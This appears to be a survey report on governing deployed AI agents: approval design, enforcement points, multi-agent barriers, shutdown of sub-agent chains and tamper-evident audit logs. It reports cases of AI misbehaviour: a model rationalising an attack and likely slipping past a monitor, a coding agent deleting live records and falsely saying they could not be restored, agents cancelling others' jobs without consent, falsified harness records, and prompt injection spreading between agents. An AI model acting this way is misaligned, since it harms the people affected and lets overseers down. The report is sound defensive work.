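A company also needs to confirm that its kill switch works. While building their system, Oswal and Cadeddu repeatedly found components that showed as healthy but didn't work, including a catalogue of alerts that nothing was evaluating. A kill switch is especially prone to this fault because it normally does nothing. The most convincing test is to use the switch on a running agent and check that the agent's next action fails.

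### Asking a person

When a system escalates an action, a person usually decides whether to allow it. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but the available evidence suggests that human approval works poorly as a routine safeguard.

Most of the testers in Anthropic's study of Claude Code did not refuse a plainly dangerous command, especially after many routine prompts. Ordinary users' high approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness, because most of the requests they approved may have been harmless.

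Agents also act faster than people can review their actions. Tallam assumes that each action takes between a tenth of a second and several seconds. An agent that acted every five seconds would generate 720 requests an hour, too many for anyone to consider carefully, and a company may run many agents at once.

A system should therefore rarely ask for human approval. It can refuse actions that a rule clearly forbids and allow routine ones without involving anyone. A person is most useful when an action is hard to reverse and the right decision depends on something the rules don't capture, such as whether a partner can be trusted with an unpublished forecast. Tallam also proposes escalating a whole plan when its risk exceeds a threshold. A person could then make one decision instead of many, although the approval should lapse if the agent departs from the plan.

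The reviewer needs to know the exact recipient and content, what the agent has read, who asked for the task, and whether anyone could undo the action. This information should come from the governing system's records, because the agent's own explanation can be misleading, as the investigation of Mythos 5 shows. The model found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project and often concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use such assistants keep these files too. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

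These justifications came from questioning the models, so they don't show what an agent would write in a request for approval. Still, a reviewer who sees only the agent's explanation may be reading a one-sided case for going ahead. Automated reviewers have the same weakness. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

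A company must also decide what triggers an approval request. It might require approval before the agent uses its "send external email" function. The report agent could then send the same report to the same partner by attaching it to a calendar invitation or uploading it to a shared folder, without triggering the rule. The agent may do this only because the first tool failed, not to avoid the check. Tallam therefore ties approval to a capability, here the ability to send company data outside, so any action that needs it triggers a request, whichever tool the agent uses. This works only if someone has correctly listed the capabilities of every tool, including less obvious ones, such as the ability to send data through calendar invitations.

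This is compatible with the proposal by Kekatos and colleagues to tie each approval to an exact recipient and amount, because the two proposals concern different stages. The capability should determine when the system asks for approval, so that the agent can't avoid the request by switching tools. The approval should then cover only the action the person saw, so that agreeing to one email doesn't authorise later ones.

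The reviewer also needs more options than yes and no. In Tallam's design, a person can answer with any of the six interventions. The compliance officer could allow the email but remove one table, or let the agent continue without access to the customer database. If nobody answers in time, the system should refuse the request, because otherwise the agent could proceed just by waiting.

### Actions that bypass the enforcement point

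These interventions apply only to actions that pass through the enforcement point. Generated code is the main way to bypass it, because a script can contact a mail server without a separate request to send an email. The governing system could inspect the script before it runs, but the script can then download more code that was not inspected.

The company can instead restrict the environment the script runs in. If the machine can't reach outside mail servers and the script has no credentials for the company's own, the email can't be sent, however the model wrote the script. The blocked mail port in AISI's simulated challenge worked this way, because it didn't depend on which tool the agent tried. Such barriers are cruder than a check on the tool call, particularly if the connection is encrypted.

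The harness may also lack the functions needed to intervene. To pause an agent, the software must save the agent's state and resume later. To roll back, it needs checkpoints and a compensating operation for each effect. Tallam acknowledges that current software falls furthest short of the design on rollback. The paper's claim that no violation can occur unseen by the governing system therefore holds only for software that gives access to all seven points. A company whose harness exposes only tool calls can still refuse or rewrite an email, but it can't stop the agent from forming the plan that led to it.

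An agent that tried to evade its checks would be even harder to govern, because it could look for any route the company had left open.

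## What must hold when several agents act together?

A company can check every action its agents take and still get a result it has forbidden. This can happen at the bank from the earlier examples, which keeps its advisory agent apart from its trading agent.

### The information barrier

Suppose the advisory agent is working on an unannounced takeover. It reads the deal file, as its job allows, and asks the trading agent to summarise recent trading in the target company's shares. The trading agent answers from its own records, as its job allows. Kaptein and colleagues point out that the advisory agent now holds information from the trading side alongside the deal data. Information can also leak the other way, because a sudden request about one company may be a sign that something is about to happen to it.

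The trading agent's execution path contains a request from a colleague, a database query and a reply. If the agent buys shares in the target the next morning, a policy that uses only this path has no basis for blocking the purchase.

The proposed remedy is the shared governance state, the Σ in the policy function. It is a ledger that records, for each active task, the highest sensitivity of the data read so far, the information barriers whose data the agent has touched, and any delegations between agents. The governing system updates the ledger whenever a tool call or delegation finishes. The barrier policy returns 1, meaning a certain violation, if the ledger shows that an agent has accessed data from one side of a barrier and the agent's next action involves the other.

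Kaptein and colleagues write that nobody can evaluate this policy from the agent's own path, which is a little too strong in the simplest case. The advisory agent's path includes the deal file, so a rule that lists which agents belong to each side could forbid it to contact the trading agent afterwards. The ledger is necessary when there is an intermediary. Suppose the advisory agent asks a research agent for a note on the target, and the research agent consults the trading agent. The research agent has never opened the deal file and belongs to neither side, so the system can refuse the second request only if it copied the barrier tag to the research agent's entry when it received the first.

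Copying tags this way means that a research agent that helps both sides would soon carry both tags and be unable to work for either. The bank could start a fresh copy of the agent for each task, but this works only if the copies don't share a memory. The ledger also has to be up to date when a policy reads it, and Kyvvu's version can lag when many agents act at once.

### What a sub-agent should pass back

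Delegation can also hide data from the policies that apply to the delegating agent. Suppose the report agent starts a sub-agent to summarise the customer records instead of reading them itself. The sub-agent reads data with a sensitivity of 6 out of 10. If it returns only a paragraph, the report agent's state vector still shows that the report agent has read nothing sensitive. In the earlier calculation, the report agent's email to a partner would then score 0.2 instead of 0.68.

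Kaptein and colleagues propose that at least the highest sensitivity and any barrier tags should pass from the sub-agent's path to its parent's state vector. They leave the rest open, including whether a sub-agent's violation score should count towards its parent's. If it counts for both, one violation may count twice against the company's risk budget. If it counts only for the sub-agent, a parent can keep its own score low by delegating every risky step.

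Other entries in the state vector need their own rules. Step counts should probably be added together, since otherwise an agent could get around a limit by splitting its task among sub-agents. Approvals should not pass back from a sub-agent to its parent, because a manager who let the sub-agent read the payroll has not agreed to let the parent email it.

Passing back the highest sensitivity can be too cautious. A sub-agent might read a confidential contract only to find out whether it expires this year. Its answer is one word, yet the parent inherits the contract's sensitivity. A company could let a fixed rule or a person lower the label for narrow answers like this. It shouldn't leave the decision to the sub-agent, because a prompt injection could make it mislabel its answer.

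A sub-agent may return much less information when it belongs to another company. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, discuss A2A, a protocol that lets agents delegate tasks to one another without having to reveal their plans, tools or prompts. This suits companies that want to keep their methods private, but Xiong and colleagues note that it makes it harder to verify results and assign liability. In principle, the other company could send a sensitivity label without revealing anything else, but the recipient would have to decide whether to trust it. Without a label, the safest course is to treat the result like a page from an unknown website.

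### Lending that is unfair only in total

Agents can also produce a forbidden result without exchanging any messages. De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, consider software components that decide on loans. The researchers work at Santander's AI lab. In their example, two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but one group has short credit histories, so estimates of its members' creditworthiness are less certain. Each component subtracts a penalty for this. Leaving out random error, the formula is

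score = estimate − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by subtracting λ times the uncertainty from the estimate, with λ set to 0.3, and requires a score of 0.50. Two applicants both have an estimate of 0.60. The one with a long history has an uncertainty of 0.30, scores 0.51 and gets the loan. The one with a shorter history has an uncertainty of 0.65, scores 0.405 and is refused. The bank checks only that each component makes the same decision for applicants with the same score. Every component passes this check, even though applicants with shorter histories get fewer loans.

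The researchers simulated 200 such components. The difference between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, even though no check failed. In a second version, a monitor tracked the combined approval rates. Whenever the difference exceeded 5 points, the monitor reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and applied a correction, which held the difference at 5.2 points.

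The simulation is weaker evidence than these numbers make it seem. The components adjust λ in response to a shared signal about losses, and the settings make almost every adjustment an increase, so the design itself makes the gap grow. The monitor also receives the exact difference without delay. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration and do not estimate effects in real banks.

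A more basic objection is that the example would work with a single component. That component would already be unfair, and the bank's check would miss the unfairness because it compares scores instead of approval rates. Checking each component's approval rates by group would catch much of the problem.

A check on the whole system is harder to replace with checks on each component when decisions build on one another. Suppose applicants must pass three components in turn, and each component approves 90% of the applicants it sees from one group and 86% from the other. The 4-point difference at each component is within a limit of 5 points. But 72.9% of the first group pass all three, compared with 63.6% of the second, a difference of more than 9 points.

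The researchers also propose a broader warning sign, which compares what all the agents are doing with what the bank expects:

M₂ = 1 − D / log 2

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. M₂ is 1 if the observed mix of decisions matches the expected mix, and 0 if the two have nothing in common. In a second simulation, M₂ warned a median of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted forbidden actions. The simulated agents always changed their harmless behaviour before doing anything forbidden, which is the situation that suits M₂ best. M₂ would miss unfairness that left the overall mix unchanged.

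### How mistakes spread between agents

Reid and colleagues describe several failures that can arise even when one company runs all the agents and the agents are meant to cooperate.

| Failure | What happens | Main causes | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | One agent misunderstands what another needs or has done | Messages in free text; instructions lost in long histories | Forms with required fields; asking when something is missing |
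| Cascading errors | Later agents accept an early mistake and build on it | Nobody compares the result with the original task | A final check against the user's request; checks at each handover; saved states to return to |
| False consensus | Agents agree on a wrong answer | Agents use the same model or defer to the majority | Different models and prompts; votes in which agents can't see one another's answers |
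| Context leakage | One principal's data appears in an answer to another | Developers train models mostly to serve one user at a time | A separate context for each principal; placeholders that trusted software fills in later |
| Drift in shared understanding | Shared facts or terms gradually stop matching reality | Agents adapt to one another without an outside reference | Recording the origin of shared files; rechecking facts against outside sources |

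Agents can miscoordinate in mundane ways. In one of the report's examples, a contractor asks a company assistant for a flight to Sydney, and the assistant passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that omits the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the assistant had used a form, an empty "departure airport" field would have prompted the booking agent to ask.

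Having agents vote corrects mistakes less reliably than it appears to. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Agreement among three agents may therefore be much weaker evidence than three independent opinions, particularly if the agents all run on the same model.

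The report describes a case of drift in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look it up, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them that it wasn't real. These models are old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. But the agents came from different developers, so using a mix of models isn't complete protection. A record of who created the file, and from what, would have let the other agents distinguish it from a real list.

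The evidence on context leakage is also dated. In 2024, Mireshghallah and colleagues reported that models summarising meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, even when explicitly told to protect it. The remedies in the table don't depend on the exact rate, because an agent can't leak data that was never in its context.

Reid and colleagues assembled these controls from other people's research and did not test them as a set. Their conversations with companies in mid-2026 suggest that few companies deliberately connect agents across different parts of the business. Agents more often interact by accident, through shared documents, calendars and code, so for most companies, recording where shared files come from is probably more urgent now than designing a good voting procedure.

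### When safety is nobody's task

Agents can also fail as a team because each one does only its own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks that forced a choice between safety and cost. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

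No software could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, so treating only 27 patients, all correctly chosen, and discharging the other 73 would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

In each team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders wrote one part each. All nine agents used the same model. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

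With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not have larger gaps on the second task, in which the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

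Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data and less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it, often because the fault lay outside their own part. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The explanation is weaker for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. A language model classified the behaviours from transcripts, so the figures depend on its accuracy.

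The researchers had agents review one another's code, gave the reviewers explicit safety instructions, and told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. None of these remedies consistently closed the gap. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for making sure the complete system met the safety goal and could change any file. On the sepsis task, teams reliably returned to the range of single agents only when they had both a safety lead and a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. The document alone helped only modestly and didn't make agents test more, so the researchers infer that it worked by making agents' decisions more cautious. The combination was also the most reliable remedy for the recommender, although Opus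 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind. In ten further tasks, where agents wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect on Opus 4.1.

Letting the safety lead change every file conflicts with least privilege, because the agent can do more damage if someone hijacks it. A company could instead let the lead block a release and send faults back to the coders, but the study didn't test this arrangement.

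The study used only Claude models. It also treats the single agent's choice as the standard, but that choice isn't necessarily right, because software that catches more cases costs more by design. Still, a company that has tested one agent and approved its balance between safety and cost would want to know that a team of agents may choose a very different balance.

### One agent each, or one for everyone?

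The agents in those teams at least had the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that serve different people and must share a scarce resource. It compares giving each user a separate agent with having a single coordinator serve them all. It covers 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, with up to five models. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings, with agents that could message one another.

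| Setting | Measure | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share an overnight computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Programmers share a queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of code added, as a share of the best feasible plan | 81% | 92% |
| Urgent patients need appointments at a full clinic | Patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

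In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The causes differed between settings. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, especially in larger groups. In teams of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5 agents took some action, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often had all the facts but booked a patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. They succeeded 81.0% of the time when they couldn't message one another and had only the shared patient notes, compared with 69.5% when they could.

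Among the personal assistants, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the user's request, but the message reached its context before the order in only 47–67% of cases.

Different remedies worked for these different failures. With a lead agent told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight shared the computing budget better than the coordinator did. Stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's success at the clinic to 95.3%. For the personal assistants, a lead made almost no difference. When failed Opus 5 cases were rerun with a lead in charge of ordering, 47.4% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they were rerun unchanged. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1%. That block is an ordinary enforcement point whose policy needs only one fact about the group.

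A good result for the group can also hide harm to one of its members. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher. A company may still want to prevent one employee's agent from cancelling another employee's work, and it can do so with normal permissions.

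The results favour using a coordinator wherever possible, but a coordinator receives every user's request in one context, an arrangement that Reid and colleagues associate with context leakage. The study's scores don't measure that risk. Colleagues who share a computing budget may accept it, but patients or competing firms probably would not. Paliskara and colleagues also note that there may be no coordinator when agents from different users happen to meet.

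### Stopping a chain of agents

Suppose an operator uses the kill switch on the report agent after it has started three sub-agents. Reid and colleagues warn that the sub-agents may keep running with nobody in charge. They propose that shutting down a parent should also shut down everything it started, that every agent should have a time limit, and that the platform should cap the number of sub-agents and the resources they use.

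In the report's version, the parent agent passes on the shutdown signal, but a parent that has crashed or been hijacked may not send it. The governing system could send the signal itself, since the ledger that Kaptein and colleagues describe already records who delegated to whom. Time limits would then stop any agents the signal missed.

Smaller changes in authority must also be passed down the delegation chain. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, realises it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Attenuating authority at the time of delegation doesn't prevent this, so the agent, and any sub-agent acting for it, must check the current limit again before committing.

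Containment may need to spread upwards and sideways as well. If a web page has hijacked a sub-agent, the sub-agent's answer may carry the planted instructions to its parent, and a shared file may carry them to agents outside the chain. Containment should therefore follow the suspect output. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose keeping a graph of how agents depend on one another through delegation, messages, shared memory, data and tools. The governing system could then find every agent that had received the output and take away its riskier tools until someone has checked that agent. Hundreds of agents might have read a popular file, so a company would probably isolate the source and just monitor the more distant agents more closely. Neither group has tested how well this works.

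### When the other agents belong to someone else

So far, one company has been able to see and stop every agent. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by the rules that any two interacting agents are certain to share.

In the first tier, a single organisation governs all the agents. It sets their permissions, keeps their logs and can test them together before launch, so it can apply all the controls described above.

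In the second case, several organisations work under common rules, as in an online marketplace. A company still governs its own agents but can't inspect its partners' agents or reverse a completed deal by itself. Even a well-designed form may not prevent misunderstandings. In one of the report's examples, a buyer's agent orders a quantity of 18 for delivery on "03-07-2026". The buyer means 18 bags of coffee on 7 March, but the supplier reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Neither company can fix this alone, so the common rules have to define the terms, and the shared platform has to provide safeguards such as joint logs and a cancellation period for both sides.

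Some failures in this tier benefit the company whose agents cause them. Pricing agents can learn that competitors match every price cut and often follow a price rise, and so keep prices high without exchanging messages. Sellers profit from this at customers' expense, so they have little reason to look for it. The marketplace has to monitor prices across all sellers, which no single seller could do. The kind of ledger Kaptein and colleagues propose covers only one organisation, and they leave open how several could share one without revealing too much to each other.

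The third tier has no common rules. A company may not know who owns the agent it is dealing with, or whether it is dealing with an agent. It can give its own agent few tools and a narrow task, treat everything it receives as untrusted, and cap what the agent can spend. Or it can adopt voluntary standards for identity and reputation and look for others that have done the same. The infrastructure for this is immature. Someone can register many identities and have them vouch for one another, so a reputation score is worthless unless each identity can be traced to a known principal. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

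Companies can also leave the first tier without noticing, as when customers start sending their own agents to a customer-service agent that was built and tested for conversations with people. Reid and colleagues point out that a company can't force agents to disclose what they are, since an undeclared agent can use the page intended for people, and capable agents increasingly pass the tests meant to keep them out.

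## How can an outsider check what an agent did?

Suppose a customer hears that the report agent tried to email her details to a partner, and the company says its governing system blocked the email. A log that the company controls can't prove this to her. Oswal and Cadeddu's proposed attestation requirement is meant to give her evidence that she can check without trusting the company.

Relying on the agent's own account is even riskier. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe a coding agent that ignored a freeze on changes and deleted live records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data, and there was no other record of what it had done.

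### A record that reveals changes

Aurite's system writes every authorisation decision to a hash-linked, signed ledger. The method is decades old:

1. The system writes the decision in a fixed format, so the same content always produces the same bytes.
2. It computes a hash of the new entry together with the previous entry's hash.
3. It signs the result with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one.

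With H as the hash function, three entries for the report agent might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read customer records: allowed | h₁ = H(entry 1) |
| 2 | Email customer list to partner: allowed | h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁) |
| 3 | Save a copy of the report: allowed | h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂) |

Suppose the email went out, and someone later changes "allowed" to "refused" in entry 2. The altered entry has a different hash, h₂′, so anyone who recomputes the hash of entry 3 from it no longer gets h₃. The forger could recompute h₃ and every hash after it, but the old signatures wouldn't match the new hashes. Aurite keeps a separate signing key for each customer in a service that never exports it, so stealing the database isn't enough to forge new signatures.

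The chain doesn't protect its last entry, because no later entry depends on it. Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* reports a test that deleted one random entry from a log in each of 2,000 trials. The chain alone revealed 88.2% of the deletions. Every deletion it missed was of a log's last entry, so the rate mostly reflects how short the logs were. Adding a periodic signed statement of which entry was the latest raised detection to 100%.

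### Checking without the operator

The customer has to run the check on a machine that the ledger's operator doesn't control. If she used the operator's website, a dishonest operator could display "verified" without checking anything. Aurite therefore lets customers export entries and verify them with a separate tool.

In *CATP* (2026), a similar design, the verifier uses a signed receipt and an exported entry, each under a kilobyte, and a description of the action. The only thing it must trust beforehand is a 113-byte public key. The customer should get this key before any dispute, because an operator could otherwise supply a forged record with a matching key. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) adds a rule that the check fails if any required item is missing, so an operator can't pass by leaving out damaging evidence.

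An operator with access to both the database and the signing keys can still rewrite entry 2, recompute the later hashes and sign them all again. The new ledger will pass every check. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge this and note that only someone holding an earlier export can show that the history changed. If the customer exported the ledger on Monday and the operator rewrote it on Tuesday, she has two conflicting versions of entry 2, both with valid signatures. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that storage that only allows additions doesn't solve this problem when the operator also runs the storage.

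The operator can also commit to its history publicly. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) group log entries into batches, hash each batch together with the previous batch's code to form a hash chain, and put the resulting 32-byte code on a public blockchain. This also exposes an operator that keeps two histories and shows them to different people, because only one can match the published codes, even if each passes verification by itself. In a small test on synthetic logs, checking against the published codes detected all of these double histories, while checking the hash chain alone detected none.

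The projected cost for 100,000 entries in batches of 100 was $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't test their system against a timestamping service or a shared public log. They accept that either may be simpler and cheaper when both sides have already agreed to use it, so the case for a blockchain is strongest when there is no such agreement.

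### What a valid record can leave out

All of these methods protect only the entries that somebody wrote. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a signed log alone can't establish that an agent had approval for every email it sent. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails and an unapproved one, and leaves the unapproved one out of its log. Its log is identical to that of an agent that sent only the two approved emails. Any rule based only on this log must give both agents the same verdict, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

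Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. To make the claim checkable, Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments sent in March. Each one needs prior approval for its exact recipient and attachment. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server records approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries.

| Available records | Verdict |
|---|---|
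| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings don't record what the agent sent |
| All three records agree about an email | That email complied |
| The gateway delivered an email, the agent logged a confirmation in its chat window, and the complete approval record has no match | The firm's claim is false |
| The server lost its approvals for the hour in question | Undecidable for that email |
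| The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four | Undecidable for the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account |

A single unapproved email disproves the claim that the agent sent only approved emails, so supporting the claim requires matching every email the gateway delivered to an approval. The firm therefore needs a record that the agent doesn't write, and it should decide in advance which records it will use to determine whether the claim is true.

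In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem in working software. They added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness falsify its record in 28 runs, either by omitting the model's reply or by inventing a sentence. The chain passed verification in all 28 because the record was already false when it was sealed. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

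Gaps in an agent's records also arise by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, its records were missing tool calls for this or a similar reason.

Reading an agent's records carefully is not enough to detect alterations. One model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of unaltered ones. Another flagged 85% of altered records but also 42% of unaltered ones. Panels of three people detected 37% of altered records.

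Checking the harness's record against a second one worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged the traffic between harness and model, the programs the harness started and the files it changed, and kept this log where the harness couldn't write to it. They then looked for anything missing from the harness's record or added to it. Using rules fixed before the runs, they found 64 of 66 alterations and had no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, and the method assumes that whoever keeps the second record is honest. The model provider's stored copies of the model calls can help check that, and in this test they matched the second record for all 708 calls.

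If the company runs both the agent and the mail gateway, the customer still depends on the company for both records. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt with its own key. A receipt from the partner's mail server could then prove that an email arrived. But many services would have to adopt the scheme. A missing receipt also wouldn't prove that the company blocked the email, because the agent could have used a service that doesn't issue receipts.

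An export can also be incomplete even when the ledger isn't. For example, ten entries may all pass verification even though the operator left out an eleventh. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore want each export to state which period it covers and whether it is complete. If the software can't determine whether an export is complete, it should mark it as incomplete. Aurite's own software got this wrong at first.

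### Working from partial evidence

An auditor may have only some of the entries, especially when several organisations hold them. Tallam argues that the auditor should still be able to work out the limits of what the agent could have done. Each entry must therefore make sense by itself, include the full delegation chain and identify the entries connected to it.

Suppose the auditor has entries 1 and 3 for the report agent, but entry 2 is missing. She must treat the gap as an unknown action, because assuming that nothing happened could hide the leak. If the missing action went through the governing system, and the delegation chain allowed only reading records and emailing partners, it was one of those two.

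Tallam tested a reconstruction program on 1,000 synthetic workflows, and its results never left out an action that had taken place. Tallam also counts it as a success that the range of possible actions never shrank as more entries became available. This result is less convincing because, by Tallam's own definition, the range should narrow. A program that always listed every conceivable action would pass both tests without helping an auditor work out what the agent did.

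### Reproducing a decision

An auditor must be able to repeat a decision to check whether the system applied its own rules correctly. Kaptein and colleagues propose recording the items below at every step. The values come from the earlier example in which the email scored 0.68.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent | The report agent and its registered details |
| Execution path, or the state vector that summarises it | Step 20 of at most 100, highest sensitivity 6 out of 10 |
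| Shared governance state at that moment | No information barriers involved |
| Proposed action | The email, with its recipient and attachment |
| Policy version | The rules and thresholds then in force |
| Score | 0.68 |
| Outcome | Held for a person to review |

The auditor runs the policies that were in force at the time on the recorded inputs and checks that they give the same score, 0.68, and the same outcome. If the company has since changed its rules, the current ones could give a different score for a decision that was scored correctly at the time. Oswal and Cadeddu also keep old definitions of action types, because "send external email" might later include calendar invitations.

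The list needs at least one addition, a reliable timestamp, because one of Kaptein and colleagues' example policies restricts agents to certain hours but their policy function does not take the time as an input. An auditor can recompute the score from the state vector alone, but needs the full path to check that the sensitivity was 6. Keeping the full path also increases the privacy risk of the record.

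Kaptein and colleagues want policies to be deterministic because otherwise an auditor couldn't tell whether a mismatch came from tampering or from chance.

When a language model judges an agent's action and a fixed rule applies the verdict, such as "hold the email if the judge objects", an auditor can confirm that the system followed the verdict but can't reproduce the verdict. She could run the judge many times on the same input to see how often it objects, if the company recorded the exact input and the same model is still available. A deterministic rule gives reproducible results, but they will be consistently wrong if the rule is badly written.

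### Finding the cause

Suppose the ledger proves that the report agent emailed customer names to a partner. The entry alone may not show whether the model, a tool description or a software component was at fault. Oswal and Cadeddu call this attribution problem unsolved.

More detailed entries can narrow an investigation. Bindschaedler and colleagues record hashes of the agent's program, the code around its tools, any added packages and the documents it retrieved. If the hash of the mail tool's code changed the day before the leak, investigators know where to look first. Storing these details in separate fields also makes the record easier to search. In one synthetic incident, a keyword search for policy checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that one.

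The list of hashes doesn't include the model or the prompt template, so a company would have to add both. It can hash its own prompt template, but if it rents the model, it has to rely on the provider's version name.

A change in a component suggests what caused the leak but doesn't prove it. Investigators could replay the task in a sandbox with the old and new tool descriptions and compare how often the leak occurs. They need many runs with each description because the model may act differently each time. A large difference would implicate the description, but the cause could also be a combination of the description and the model, such as wording that misleads one model and not another. In that case, investigators can use the records to help explain the leak, but not to settle who should bear the blame.

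### The verifier that verified nothing

The governing system's own checks can also fail unnoticed. Oswal and Cadeddu report that a verifier in their system showed as ready for fifty days while it verified nothing. Another component was meant to report when the system wasn't ready, but could never do so. They trace these failures to status signals that depended on the absence of reported problems. A verifier that has checked nothing has found no errors, so it looked the same as one that was working.

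A verifier should report how many entries it has checked, which was the latest, and when it checked them. If the ledger has grown by 10,000 entries since yesterday and the verifier's count hasn't changed, something is wrong even if it has reported no errors. A separate system should raise the alarm, because a disconnected verifier can't be relied on to report its own failure. Customers who verify their own exports provide another safeguard, since their tool runs independently of Aurite's systems.

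A rising count shows that the verifier is running, but not that it can detect a forgery. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for infrastructure that connects agents, recommends testing services with both valid requests and requests that should fail. The company could add a broken link and a false signature to a test copy of the ledger and confirm that the verifier rejects both.

An outsider should repeat tests that plant faults to see whether a check catches them, because a check that once worked can become what *Bounded Loops* (2026) calls "hollow", meaning that it still runs but no longer blocks anything because the material it examines has changed so much. This can go unnoticed because people complain only when a check rejects legitimate work. The planted faults also need to vary. In the paper's experiment, checks that had accepted none of 209 faulty items accepted 14 of 60 when the researchers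 introduced a new kind of fault.

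## How do proposed architectures combine the requirements?

A company needs identity checks, authorisation, intervention and records to work together on the same action. Suppose the report agent has read confidential customer records and now proposes to email the quarterly report to a partner. Four published designs could check this email before it is sent. They differ in which part of the system makes the decision and what information it has.

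### One decision, enforced in four layers

At most large companies, an outgoing email already passes through several layers of protection. Network controls limit which machines may connect, identity systems check who is acting, endpoint controls check that the computer or container running the software is in an approved state, and data controls limit which information may go where. Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (June 2026) calls these layers planes and adds a fifth, the reasoning plane, which decides whether an action may go ahead. Despite its name, the reasoning plane is part of the governing system, not the agent's model.

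Tallam argues against letting each layer decide separately because each has only part of the context. For example, when an agent tries to send an email, the firewall may allow the connection to the mail server, the identity system may recognise the agent's credential, the container may pass its check, and the data filter may find no account numbers in the message. All four layers approve the email, but none takes into account that the agent has just read customer records or that its authority came from a sales manager who may not share them. An investigator would also have to piece together four separate logs.

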